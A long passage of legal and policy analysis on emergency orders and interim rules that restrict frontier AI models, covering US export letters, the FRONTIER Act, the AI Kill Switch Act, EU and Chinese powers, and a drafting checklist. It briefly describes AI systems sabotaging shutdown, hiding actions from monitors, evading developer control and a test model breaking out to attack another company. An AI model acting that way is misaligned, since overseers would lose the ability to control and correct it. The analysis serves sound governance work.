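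Congress's actions suggest a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users who access controlled US technology remotely. The Senate had not passed it by November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. However, courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law.

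Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the order. If officials believe that a way around the model's safeguards could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good reason for a government to have such a power, but it does not show that Congress granted it. The text of the regulations favors the challengers on ordinary access to a hosted model. The government's position is much stronger on weights, and arguable on particular dangerous answers.

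Commerce kept its broad reading when it eased the order. Tech Policy Press reports that the department's letter partly releasing Mythos 5 removed the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, and expressly mentioned deemed exports.

### How a court might review an export order

Legion LegalTech, a US company whose product relied on Fable 5, sued on 23 June 2026. The company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint alleges that the order exceeds the authority granted by the ECRA, which is a kind of claim courts can still hear despite the limits on review.

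Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Courts rarely decide whether an order was lawful once it has ended, so a government can use a doubtful power for a few weeks with little risk of a ruling against it. The company that received the order may also prefer to negotiate. HSF Kramer (2026) observes that Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of challenging the controls in court, and suggests that other companies might get faster results the same way. This may be good advice for a company that wants its product back, but it leaves open whether the next order would be lawful.

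A dispute over a different power shows what fuller review involves. In early 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and told federal agencies to stop using its products. When Anthropic sued, the government had to submit the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind the decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) begins by describing that record as "slim". An agency that acts before completing its risk assessment will usually have a slim record too, so it has much to gain from a statute under which a court may never examine that record.

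Commerce might have relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so applying the Act to a hosted model would be less of a departure. But the president would need a declared national emergency arising from a foreign threat, and the statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the Act would be an even weaker legal basis than the ECRA.

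### The remote-access rule of November 2026

In November 2026 BIS extended its claim of authority to rented chips, this time with a general rule. The interim final rule took effect on publication on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use controlled chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, or owned by such companies.

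BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. The legal problem resembles the one with Fable 5, but BIS has a stronger argument here because the chips are physical goods that somebody exported, and BIS has long controlled what people may do with certain exports after they arrive. Its argument is weaker where it appears to regulate the computing service itself.

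The rule, which BIS adopted without prior comment, also lets it act company by company, by sending "is informed" letters about chips that might end up serving the restricted customers. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

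### Executive Order 14409: voluntary review

President Trump took a very different approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, in which the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

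The review assesses models before release, so in principle nobody needs to impose a restriction before studying the danger. But the order gives the government no way to make a developer wait. It states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A president could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone in any case, because only Congress can grant the power to require a licence.

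Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order sets no penalty for staying out of the review, but companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other companies' models. Export control is a bigger threat. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review became "voluntary" in name only once Commerce had acted against Anthropic. Two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after officials had reportedly approved the launch.

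The Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration, but its account of the incentives is convincing. A developer that refuses a request now knows that an export letter may follow within hours. The Center's claim that the letter contradicted the executive order is legally weaker, because the order states only that the section itself does not authorise licensing, and Commerce claimed its authority from the ECRA.

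Informal pressure is harder to challenge than an order because a company that agrees to delay a release has no official decision to take to court. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether officials applied a consistent standard. The administration reportedly completed the review framework in early August 2026 but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this informal arrangement with a clear temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein also calls for a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process.

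### European Union: urgent data-protection measures

In the EU, the power that authorities have used to quickly stop an AI service comes from data-protection law. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can temporarily or permanently limit a company's processing of personal data, or ban it. The authority needs data-protection grounds, so it could act against a chatbot that uses people's data unlawfully, but not against a model merely because it helps with biological weapons.

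When a company operates across the EU, the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment normally leads and consults the others before deciding. In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 of the GDPR lets another authority skip this process and adopt temporary measures if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only in that authority's own country and for at most three months. The authority must also send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

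Article 66 postpones this consultation. The GDPR does not require an impact assessment for an order against a single company, so there is none to postpone. Italy's data protection authority relied on Article 58 when it restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. It did not need Article 66 because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so no other authority was in the lead.

The Board and the courts have both examined claims of urgency. In 2021 the Hamburg authority temporarily banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, then asked the Board for a final decision covering the whole EU. The Board refused because Hamburg had not shown that the matter was urgent. In 2023 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, temporarily banned Meta from using personal data for behavioural advertising. An Oslo court refused to suspend the ban, and the Board later ordered a permanent one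 across Europe. A company can challenge an order in the courts of the country whose authority issued it.

Developers' own assessments may give an authority some evidence before it acts. Levi and colleagues note that EU and UK authorities may expect a developer to consult them when its data-protection impact assessment shows that a high risk remains.

### European Union: the AI Act

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act directly against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request measures from the provider. Under Article 93, these include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

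Article 93 allows the Commission to ask for safeguards against a systemic risk once its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could order a recall before it had evaluated the model. A court might well reject this reading, because it would be strange if the more drastic measure needed less evidence. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, which is hard to show without evidence about the risk.

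The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no separate procedure for interim measures against general-purpose models. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does have a procedure for interim measures. A provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. National authorities can restrict an AI *system*, such as a recruitment tool, but normally only after they have evaluated it and the company has failed to correct the problem.

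### European Union: proposals without an impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 Better Regulation guidelines call for an impact assessment before any proposal that is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The Commission can exempt itself, for example when it considers a matter too urgent, and then publish a shorter document setting out the evidence no later than three months after the proposal. It proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI in 2025 without a full impact assessment.

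The derogation saves drafting time, but it does not restrict any model, because a proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt it. The derogation also does not change the risk assessment.

EU courts give the legislature considerable freedom to act early. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the European Commission quickly proposed tighter firearms rules without an impact assessment, and the Czech Republic later challenged the resulting directive. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in 2019, ruling that legislators should normally have an impact assessment but can do without one if they have enough other information to judge whether the measure is proportionate.

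The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been stricter. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, partly because it had not properly justified the urgency. Her findings do not bind the Commission or affect the validity of a law.

### China: interim measures

In China, "interim measures" are usually ordinary binding rules that a ministry or regulator expects to revise. The State Council, China's cabinet, used the "interim" label in the same way for its Interim Regulations on Value-Added Tax, which took effect in 1994 and stayed in force until a permanent law replaced them in January 2026.

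The regulator can use this form without an emergency, and it may still consult first. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023 and took comments for a month. In July, it and six other bodies issued a considerably narrower final version. For example, the final measures exempt research and development that does not involve a service to the public.

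The 2023 measures have no end date and do not oblige the regulator to assess their effects. They do require providers whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment of the service and register its algorithm.

The measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services such as AI companions. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 followed the same pattern, with no expiry date and no requirement for the regulator to review the rule. Under the draft, providers would have to assess a service's safety at launch and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

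China has a general procedure for reviewing rules after adoption. State Council regulations on rulemaking allow ministries to evaluate a rule once it is in force and use the results when deciding whether to amend or repeal it, but nobody outside the government can compel them to do so.

Court review is also narrow. A company cannot sue to annul a ministry's rule. It can challenge a penalty or order imposed under the rule, and the court may then decline to apply a provision that conflicts with higher law, but the rule stays in force for everyone else.

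### The powers compared

| Power | Condition for using it | Analysis it lets the authority skip or postpone | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA good-cause exception (US) | Usual procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest; the agency gives reasons in the rule | Public comment and the small-business analysis | A court can reject the reasons and set the rule aside |
| APA foreign-affairs exception (US) | The rule involves a foreign affairs function | The same | A court can decide that the exception does not apply |
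| Emergency clause of Executive Order 12866 (US) | An emergency, or a legal deadline too short for normal review | Cost-benefit analysis and White House review, as far as necessary | None under the order itself |
| Export rule under the ECRA (US) | The subject falls within export control; no urgency needed | Public comment and the small-business analysis | Mainly constitutional claims and claims that BIS clearly exceeded the statute |
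| "Is informed" letter (US) | BIS finds a risk of a use or user that the export regulations cover | Public comment and any impact assessment; BIS need not publish a risk assessment | The same as for an export rule, though the letter may end before a court rules |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | The developer agrees to take part | None; review comes before release | Little to challenge, because the order imposes no duty on developers |
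| GDPR Articles 58 and 66 (EU) | Data-protection grounds; for Article 66, also exceptional circumstances and urgency | Under Article 66, consultation with other authorities | National courts |
| AI Act Article 93 (EU) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; safeguards against a systemic risk need an evaluation that raised serious concern | Possibly the evaluation, for a restriction or recall | EU courts |
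| Better Regulation derogation (EU) | The Commission accepts a reason such as urgency | The impact assessment of a proposal | EU courts can ask whether legislators had enough other information |
| Interim measures (China) | Ordinary rulemaking authority; no urgency needed | Any impact assessment, with no date for completing it | No direct challenge to the rule; companies can challenge its application to them |

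## Writing the emergency order or interim rule

Once officials have identified a legal power to act, they must write down what the company has to stop doing, why, and what would end the restriction. The most detailed US template for such an order is Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model.

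The Secretary would act in two stages. A *provisional order* takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A *final order* needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force.

### The trigger

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill first defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

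- It gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already get elsewhere in similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

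A catastrophic risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending". This wording is loose because it applies to the risk rather than the harm. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a foreseeable risk today, so a determined Secretary could call almost any catastrophic risk imminent. A tighter clause would require that the harm, or an irreversible step, could plausibly happen before the full assessment is finished, since that is the period an early order is meant to cover. The drawback is that officials often know even less about the timing of a danger than about its size.

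The trigger also specifies no probability and requires no comparison with the burden the order would impose. Elsewhere, the bill requires auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Omitting such a comparison makes the emergency power faster to use, but a Secretary who never estimates the burden may overlook a less restrictive measure, such as the filter in the ministry's example. Adding a paragraph on the expected burden would not delay the order much.

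Emergency orders can apply to any developer that has trained or started training a frontier model, regardless of its revenue. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations. The July text contains a drafting error: its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)", but the definitions in that section are numbered, not lettered. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but a company fighting an emergency order has good reason to argue that the order does not cover it.

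### The provisional order

To issue a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can make that determination "whether or not a technical assessment" exists. The Secretary must state the preliminary basis in the order. Section 8 sets no minimum amount of evidence for this stage, so a single unconfirmed report might be enough.

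A low standard is useful because the first sign of danger may be one alarming test result, and confirming it before acting would use up the weeks that the order is meant to save. But a low standard also gives the Secretary the most freedom when the government knows the least. A modest requirement would be for the Secretary to identify in the order at least one specific observation, such as a test result or an incident, and state what remains uncertain about it.

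The FRONTIER Act would create one source of such evidence. Very large developers, those with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. An auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and smaller developers would have no such auditor.

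Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. This *opportunity to cure* may make the order unnecessary, because the developer may be able to switch off a dangerous feature within hours or show that a test was faulty. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close to wait, but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to cure afterwards.

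If advance notice would give the developer time to publish the model's weights, the Secretary could first issue a narrow order barring publication, then hear from the developer before restricting anything else.

The bill also forbids a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Without this rule, a Secretary could keep a model off the market indefinitely by issuing one provisional order after another.

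### The written finding

To issue a final order, the Secretary must set out the facts behind the finding and the main reasons for it. The bill also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding. In that case, the Secretary must apply those methods to the developer's activity before making the finding.

Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could restrict a model, and renew the restriction every 90 days, without ever preparing a technical assessment. The clause also creates a bad incentive, since publishing methods makes the department's own orders harder to issue.

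The sponsors may have wanted to avoid a different problem. AI test methods become outdated quickly, and there may be no method for a danger that has just appeared. If every final order required an assessment by a published method, the government could not act on new dangers, and companies would challenge the methods as well as the orders.

Drafters could avoid both problems by requiring, before any final order, an assessment that uses the best available methods and explains their limits. They could also set a date by which the department must publish methods for assessing the dangers it already knows about. Section 8 would then keep its flexibility for the provisional order, where it is most useful.

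Under the bill, the Secretary alone makes the decision but must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security. This avoids a deadlock in an emergency, but it also lets the Secretary overrule the department's senior AI official. Section 8 does not require the order to mention any disagreement. Including a sentence on the Under Secretary's advice would help a court or congressional committee judge the order later.

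### Restricting part of a model's use

An order can cover only some users, uses or channels of access, and it can depend on whether the developer has certain safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could allow a model in a chat product but forbid customers to build their own agents with it, or could allow the model only with a particular filter.

Section 8 permits narrow orders but does not require them at the outset. The pressure to narrow an order comes from the rules for lifting it. The Secretary must rescind any part of an order if the activity it restricts would not present an imminent catastrophic risk if it were unrestricted. The developer can apply for rescission immediately, and the Secretary then has 14 days to answer.

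A restriction that is written narrowly may be very broad in practice, as happened when Commerce barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. Section 8 would also allow restrictions by category of person. It requires a compliance timeline, but it does not require the Secretary to ask whether the company can comply in the intended way.

An order also needs to let the risk assessment continue. The bill's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so an order against deployment alone would not cut off outside evaluators. But an order against internal use or development could stop the developer's own safety tests or efforts to fix the problem, unless it expressly allows that work.

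### Modified and derived models

A developer could evade an order on a named model by changing the model slightly and renaming it. Section 8 therefore extends the order to any model that someone bound by it makes by changing the original's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. Such changes include *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose), compressing the model, and merging it with another.

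The order also covers *derived models*, which are models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations, if the developer develops them after receiving the order. Otherwise, a developer could copy the dangerous abilities into a new model without reusing the original weights.

Both extensions can also cover safer models. A developer might fine-tune the original to remove the dangerous ability, and the order would still cover the result. Developers also often use one generation of models to produce training data for the next, so an order on a single model could delay its successor. The phrase "in substantial part" gives developers little guidance on how much of this data is too much. The simplest remedy is an exception for any version that passes a named test.

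The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. That would probably include a cloud company that hosts the model for the developer, but would not normally include someone who downloads published weights and runs them independently. Section 8 is therefore much more useful before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterwards.

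### Required contents and lifting conditions

Every order must name the developer and the model, and describe "with reasonable particularity" the activity that creates the risk. It must also state its reasons, the restrictions, the timeline for compliance and the criteria for rescission. If the developer could remove the danger through corrective action, the order must describe that action. The Secretary can still issue an order when no such action exists.

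The duty to state rescission criteria is one of the best features of the FRONTIER Act, because it requires the Secretary to decide at the start what would justify lifting the order. But the bill does not require measurable criteria. "The Secretary is satisfied that the developer has reduced the risk" would arguably comply, even though it gives the developer nothing definite to work towards. A better criterion would name a test, who will run it and the passing score.

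The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets the criteria or if the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground protects a developer from criteria that turn out to be wrong. Suppose an order required a filter to block 99% of dangerous requests, and evaluators then found that the model could not answer those requests usefully even without the filter. The Secretary would have to lift the order even if the filter blocked only 95% of them.

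The Secretary must put any refusal in writing. The Secretary can then quickly reject further applications that contain no substantial new information, which stops a company from overwhelming the department with repeated requests.

### Publication and review

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security. The Secretary need not publish a provisional order, but must give congressional committees a copy within three days and notify them within seven days of its ending. A provisional order could therefore lapse without the government publishing anything about it. Secrecy can be sensible while a vulnerability remains open, but there seems to be little reason not to publish a redacted order after it has lapsed.

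A developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to ask the Commerce Department for an expedited hearing. The department must make available all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. It has 30 days from the request to decide, so a developer may wait up to 40 days after receiving the order. The Secretary makes the final decision, possibly after a hearing before an officer the Secretary has chosen.

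Ordinary court review begins only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington then has exclusive jurisdiction and must set a schedule within ten days. The court can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, and it can also review the provisional order that came first. If the provisional order lapses without a final order, this review never becomes available, so a Secretary who expected to lose in court could let the order lapse to avoid a ruling.

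The bill makes an exception for constitutional claims against Section 8 itself or against the Secretary's authority. The bill is less clear on whether a developer could immediately argue that a particular order violates its constitutional rights. Defying the order to get a hearing would be reckless, because it risks civil penalties of up to $10m a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

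Delaying court review has some advantages. A judge who saw the case on the second day would have little evidence to examine, and might lift the order on a dangerous model because the government had not yet written its reasons down properly. The administrative hearing at least produces a record. But during the delay, a company could lose weeks of business on weak evidence, and could appeal only to the department that issued the order. The government might also win concessions from a company just by threatening such an order.

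A middle course would let a court hear a limited challenge within days while the order stays in force. The court would ask only whether the Secretary had identified real evidence and restricted no more than that evidence could justify. It could also continue the case after the order lapsed, so the government could not avoid a judgment by waiting.

Section 8 may contain an accidental version of this. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue over a restriction "not taken in accordance with this section", and might argue that this covers a provisional order without the required contents. The government would answer that the only exception to the bar on early review is for constitutional claims. Drafters should settle the question before it reaches a court.

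The exclusivity clause is meant to stop officials from using a less demanding power, as Commerce arguably did with its export letter. But it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so officials who preferred export controls could avoid it by saying they were worried about espionage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, takes a different approach to the trigger. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds of covered incident:

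- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100m of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

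Three of the four require no actual harm, so although the bill makes the government wait for an event, some of the events may be quite minor. The bill allows action later than the FRONTIER Act does in some cases and earlier in others.

| Situation | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| A test suggests that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | The Secretary could act | No power, because nothing has happened outside testing |
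| A widely used agent hides its actions from a monitor but causes no harm | Only if this points to a risk of catastrophic harm | The Secretary could act |
| A widely used agent unintentionally causes $150m of damage | Only if much greater damage is foreseeable | The Secretary could act |
| An unreleased model breaks out of a test and attacks another company | The Secretary could act if catastrophic harm is foreseeable | Doubtful |

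The last case resembles the breach at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Its sponsors could argue that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of the test, but they would do better to write this into the bill.

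The revenue threshold has a similar problem. A company must have earned at least $500m from the technology in the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from the particular model, the bill would not cover a model in the year of its release, because the model would have no revenue from the year before. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

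A government that waits for an incident can point to something that happened, so it relies less on a forecast and is less likely to stop a harmless model. But the first incident may be the catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act would be little use against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the government would have to wait until somebody had used it.

Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending certain accounts to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department must then verify. The duty to preserve data, which Section 8 lacks, is useful because a company that shuts a system down in a hurry may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

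The bill also requires large companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, so that a shutdown is already feasible when an emergency begins. Supporters think this would help the industry too. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will be able to use them in more valuable markets.

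Court review is available much sooner than under Section 8. A company can petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It also has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer, and if it does not, the request fails. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders.

The main weakness is that an order has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. It could remain in force long after the company had fixed the problem, unless officials lifted it or a court intervened. Section 8 is clearly better on this point.

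### California's proposal

California may adopt a third version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. But in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies, he asked state agencies to recommend such a requirement, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November.

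According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive effective measure and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The developer would have to comply while a court considered the order, but could request a temporary injunction right away.

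This approach combines features that the federal bills keep separate. It would allow action before an incident, as the FRONTIER Act would, and give the developer early access to a court, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. "Compelling evidence" is a higher standard than a preliminary determination. It may be too high for an order that officials must issue within hours, especially if a judge later reads it to require a nearly complete assessment.

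The state would normally act only after the company had failed to. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes the power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. This lets developers, who know their systems best, respond first. Drafters would still need to say how long the state must wait for the company to act, since a slow response may be as harmful as a refusal.

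Under the proposal, developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent experts would test these plans regularly. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* notes that the agencies treat a complete shutdown as a last resort and concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

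After each order, California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. Neither federal bill requires such an investigation, although both require reports to Congress. An investigation would help officials write the next order, but it could improve the current one only if the investigators reported while that order was still in force.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and members could introduce bills from 7 December. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on auditing and incident reporting, which are a large part of California's plan. It does not mention state shutdown orders, and its exclusivity clause applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose some of the information it would need to decide when to do so.

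### Where the federal bills stand

Neither federal bill had become law by the end of November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Trahan circulated an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but that no bill text had been released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that it would expand incident reporting and require audits of *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes concerns emergency orders, so the July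 text of Section 8 remains the version to work from.

### Provisional thresholds in general rules

Unlike an emergency order, which names its target, a general rule must define whom it covers, and officials may need to start before they have settled the definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and red-team results. It directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would bring a model within the rule, and set a provisional threshold to apply until then.

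Until Commerce did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The provisional thresholds therefore applied for as long as the order was in force, about 15 months.

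Starting with a rough threshold was reasonable because developers could tell whether the rule covered them, and the government did not have to wait for a perfect definition. A mistake would also have done fairly little harm, since the rule required reports and did not forbid anything. A ban that used the same threshold would need more justification.

The order's weakness was that it set no deadline for replacing its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both use the same threshold to define a frontier model. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but never lower it, which would protect smaller developers from a rule that keeps expanding. But as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

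The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold in dollars, covering systems whose training computation would cost more than $100m at current cloud prices. If the price of computation halves, a model needs twice as much computation to reach the threshold, so each year that prices fall, the rule exempts larger training runs unless officials adjust it. The duty to update the definitions annually is therefore essential. A rule with a provisional threshold needs to name the official responsible for replacing it, set a date for doing so, and allow the official to raise or lower it.

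### A drafting checklist

The sample wording below is for an order against a model that might help an amateur produce a pathogen. The facts and numbers are invented.

1. *Minimum evidence on record.* State what officials observed and what they still do not know. "On 3 March, the model correctly answered 14 of 20 laboratory questions that untrained volunteers could not answer. We do not yet know whether this would help them complete the work."

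2. *Narrowest workable scope.* Restrict the dangerous use and protect the assessment. "The company may not offer the model to the public unless it blocks these answers. It may continue testing and repairing the model, and may give evaluators full access."

3. *Feasibility of compliance.* Ask the company what it can actually do before choosing the restriction, or immediately afterwards if there is no time. "The company can block these answers for all users within 24 hours. It cannot reliably do so for some users only."

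4. *Lifting conditions.* Name a test and a result. "We will lift this order if testers spend ten working days attacking the filter and get a usable answer to no more than one of 200 questions."

5. *A named assessor.* Say who will do the work and what access they will have. "The national AI institute will run the test. The company must give it a version of the model without trained refusals by 8 March."

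6. *An end date.* Put a calendar date in the order, so that nobody has to take a decision for it to end. "This order takes effect on 5 March and ends on 3 June."

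## Setting the length of the assessment window

The sample order in the checklist lasts 90 days, but officials could have chosen 45 or 180. The length determines which tests they can finish and how long a harmless model stays off the market. Existing laws offer several precedents, which differ more in what happens when an authority misses its deadline than in how long they allow.

### Four clocks

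An early rule can have four separate dates:

- The *effective date* is when companies must start to comply.
- The *comment deadline* is the last day for the public to send in evidence and objections.
- The *assessment deadline* is when the government must finish the analysis it postponed.
- The *end date* is when the rule stops binding anyone.

They are easy to confuse. A "60-day interim rule" might expire after 60 days, or it might bind indefinitely and have a 60-day comment period. A US interim final rule normally has an effective date and a comment deadline but neither of the other two.

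Suppose a ministry restricts a model on 1 March, takes comments until 30 April and promises a risk assessment by 28 August, 180 days after the start. If the order has no end date and the assessment is late, the restriction stays in force. It continues to cost $60m a month, as in the earlier example, and the ministry pays none of it. Officials who expect an embarrassing result also have a reason to leave the work unfinished. If the order instead expires on 28 August unless the ministry has published the assessment, the ministry loses the restriction by being late.

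That link also has a drawback, because a late assessment would release a dangerous model as well as a safe one. If the ministry still thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, each month without the restriction brings an expected $100m of harm and saves only $60m. A short extension under strict conditions is therefore useful.

The end date can also come too early. If an order lasts 45 days and the tests take two months, officials must decide whether to extend it before they have the results. The end date should fall a week or two after the assessment deadline, so that officials have time to read the assessment.

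### Existing time limits

| Limit | Length | What the authority must do in that time | If it misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Flexibility Act, section 608 (US) | 180 days from publication of the final rule | Complete the analysis of effects on small entities | The rule lapses, and the agency cannot reissue it until the analysis is complete |
| Emergency workplace standard (US) | Six months from publication | Adopt a permanent standard | The statute states no consequence |
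| Emergency regulation (California) | 180 days, plus up to two extensions of at most 90 days each | Complete the ordinary rulemaking procedure | The regulation is repealed automatically |
| GDPR Article 66 (EU) | At most three months | Nothing, unless it wants the measures to continue | The measures end |
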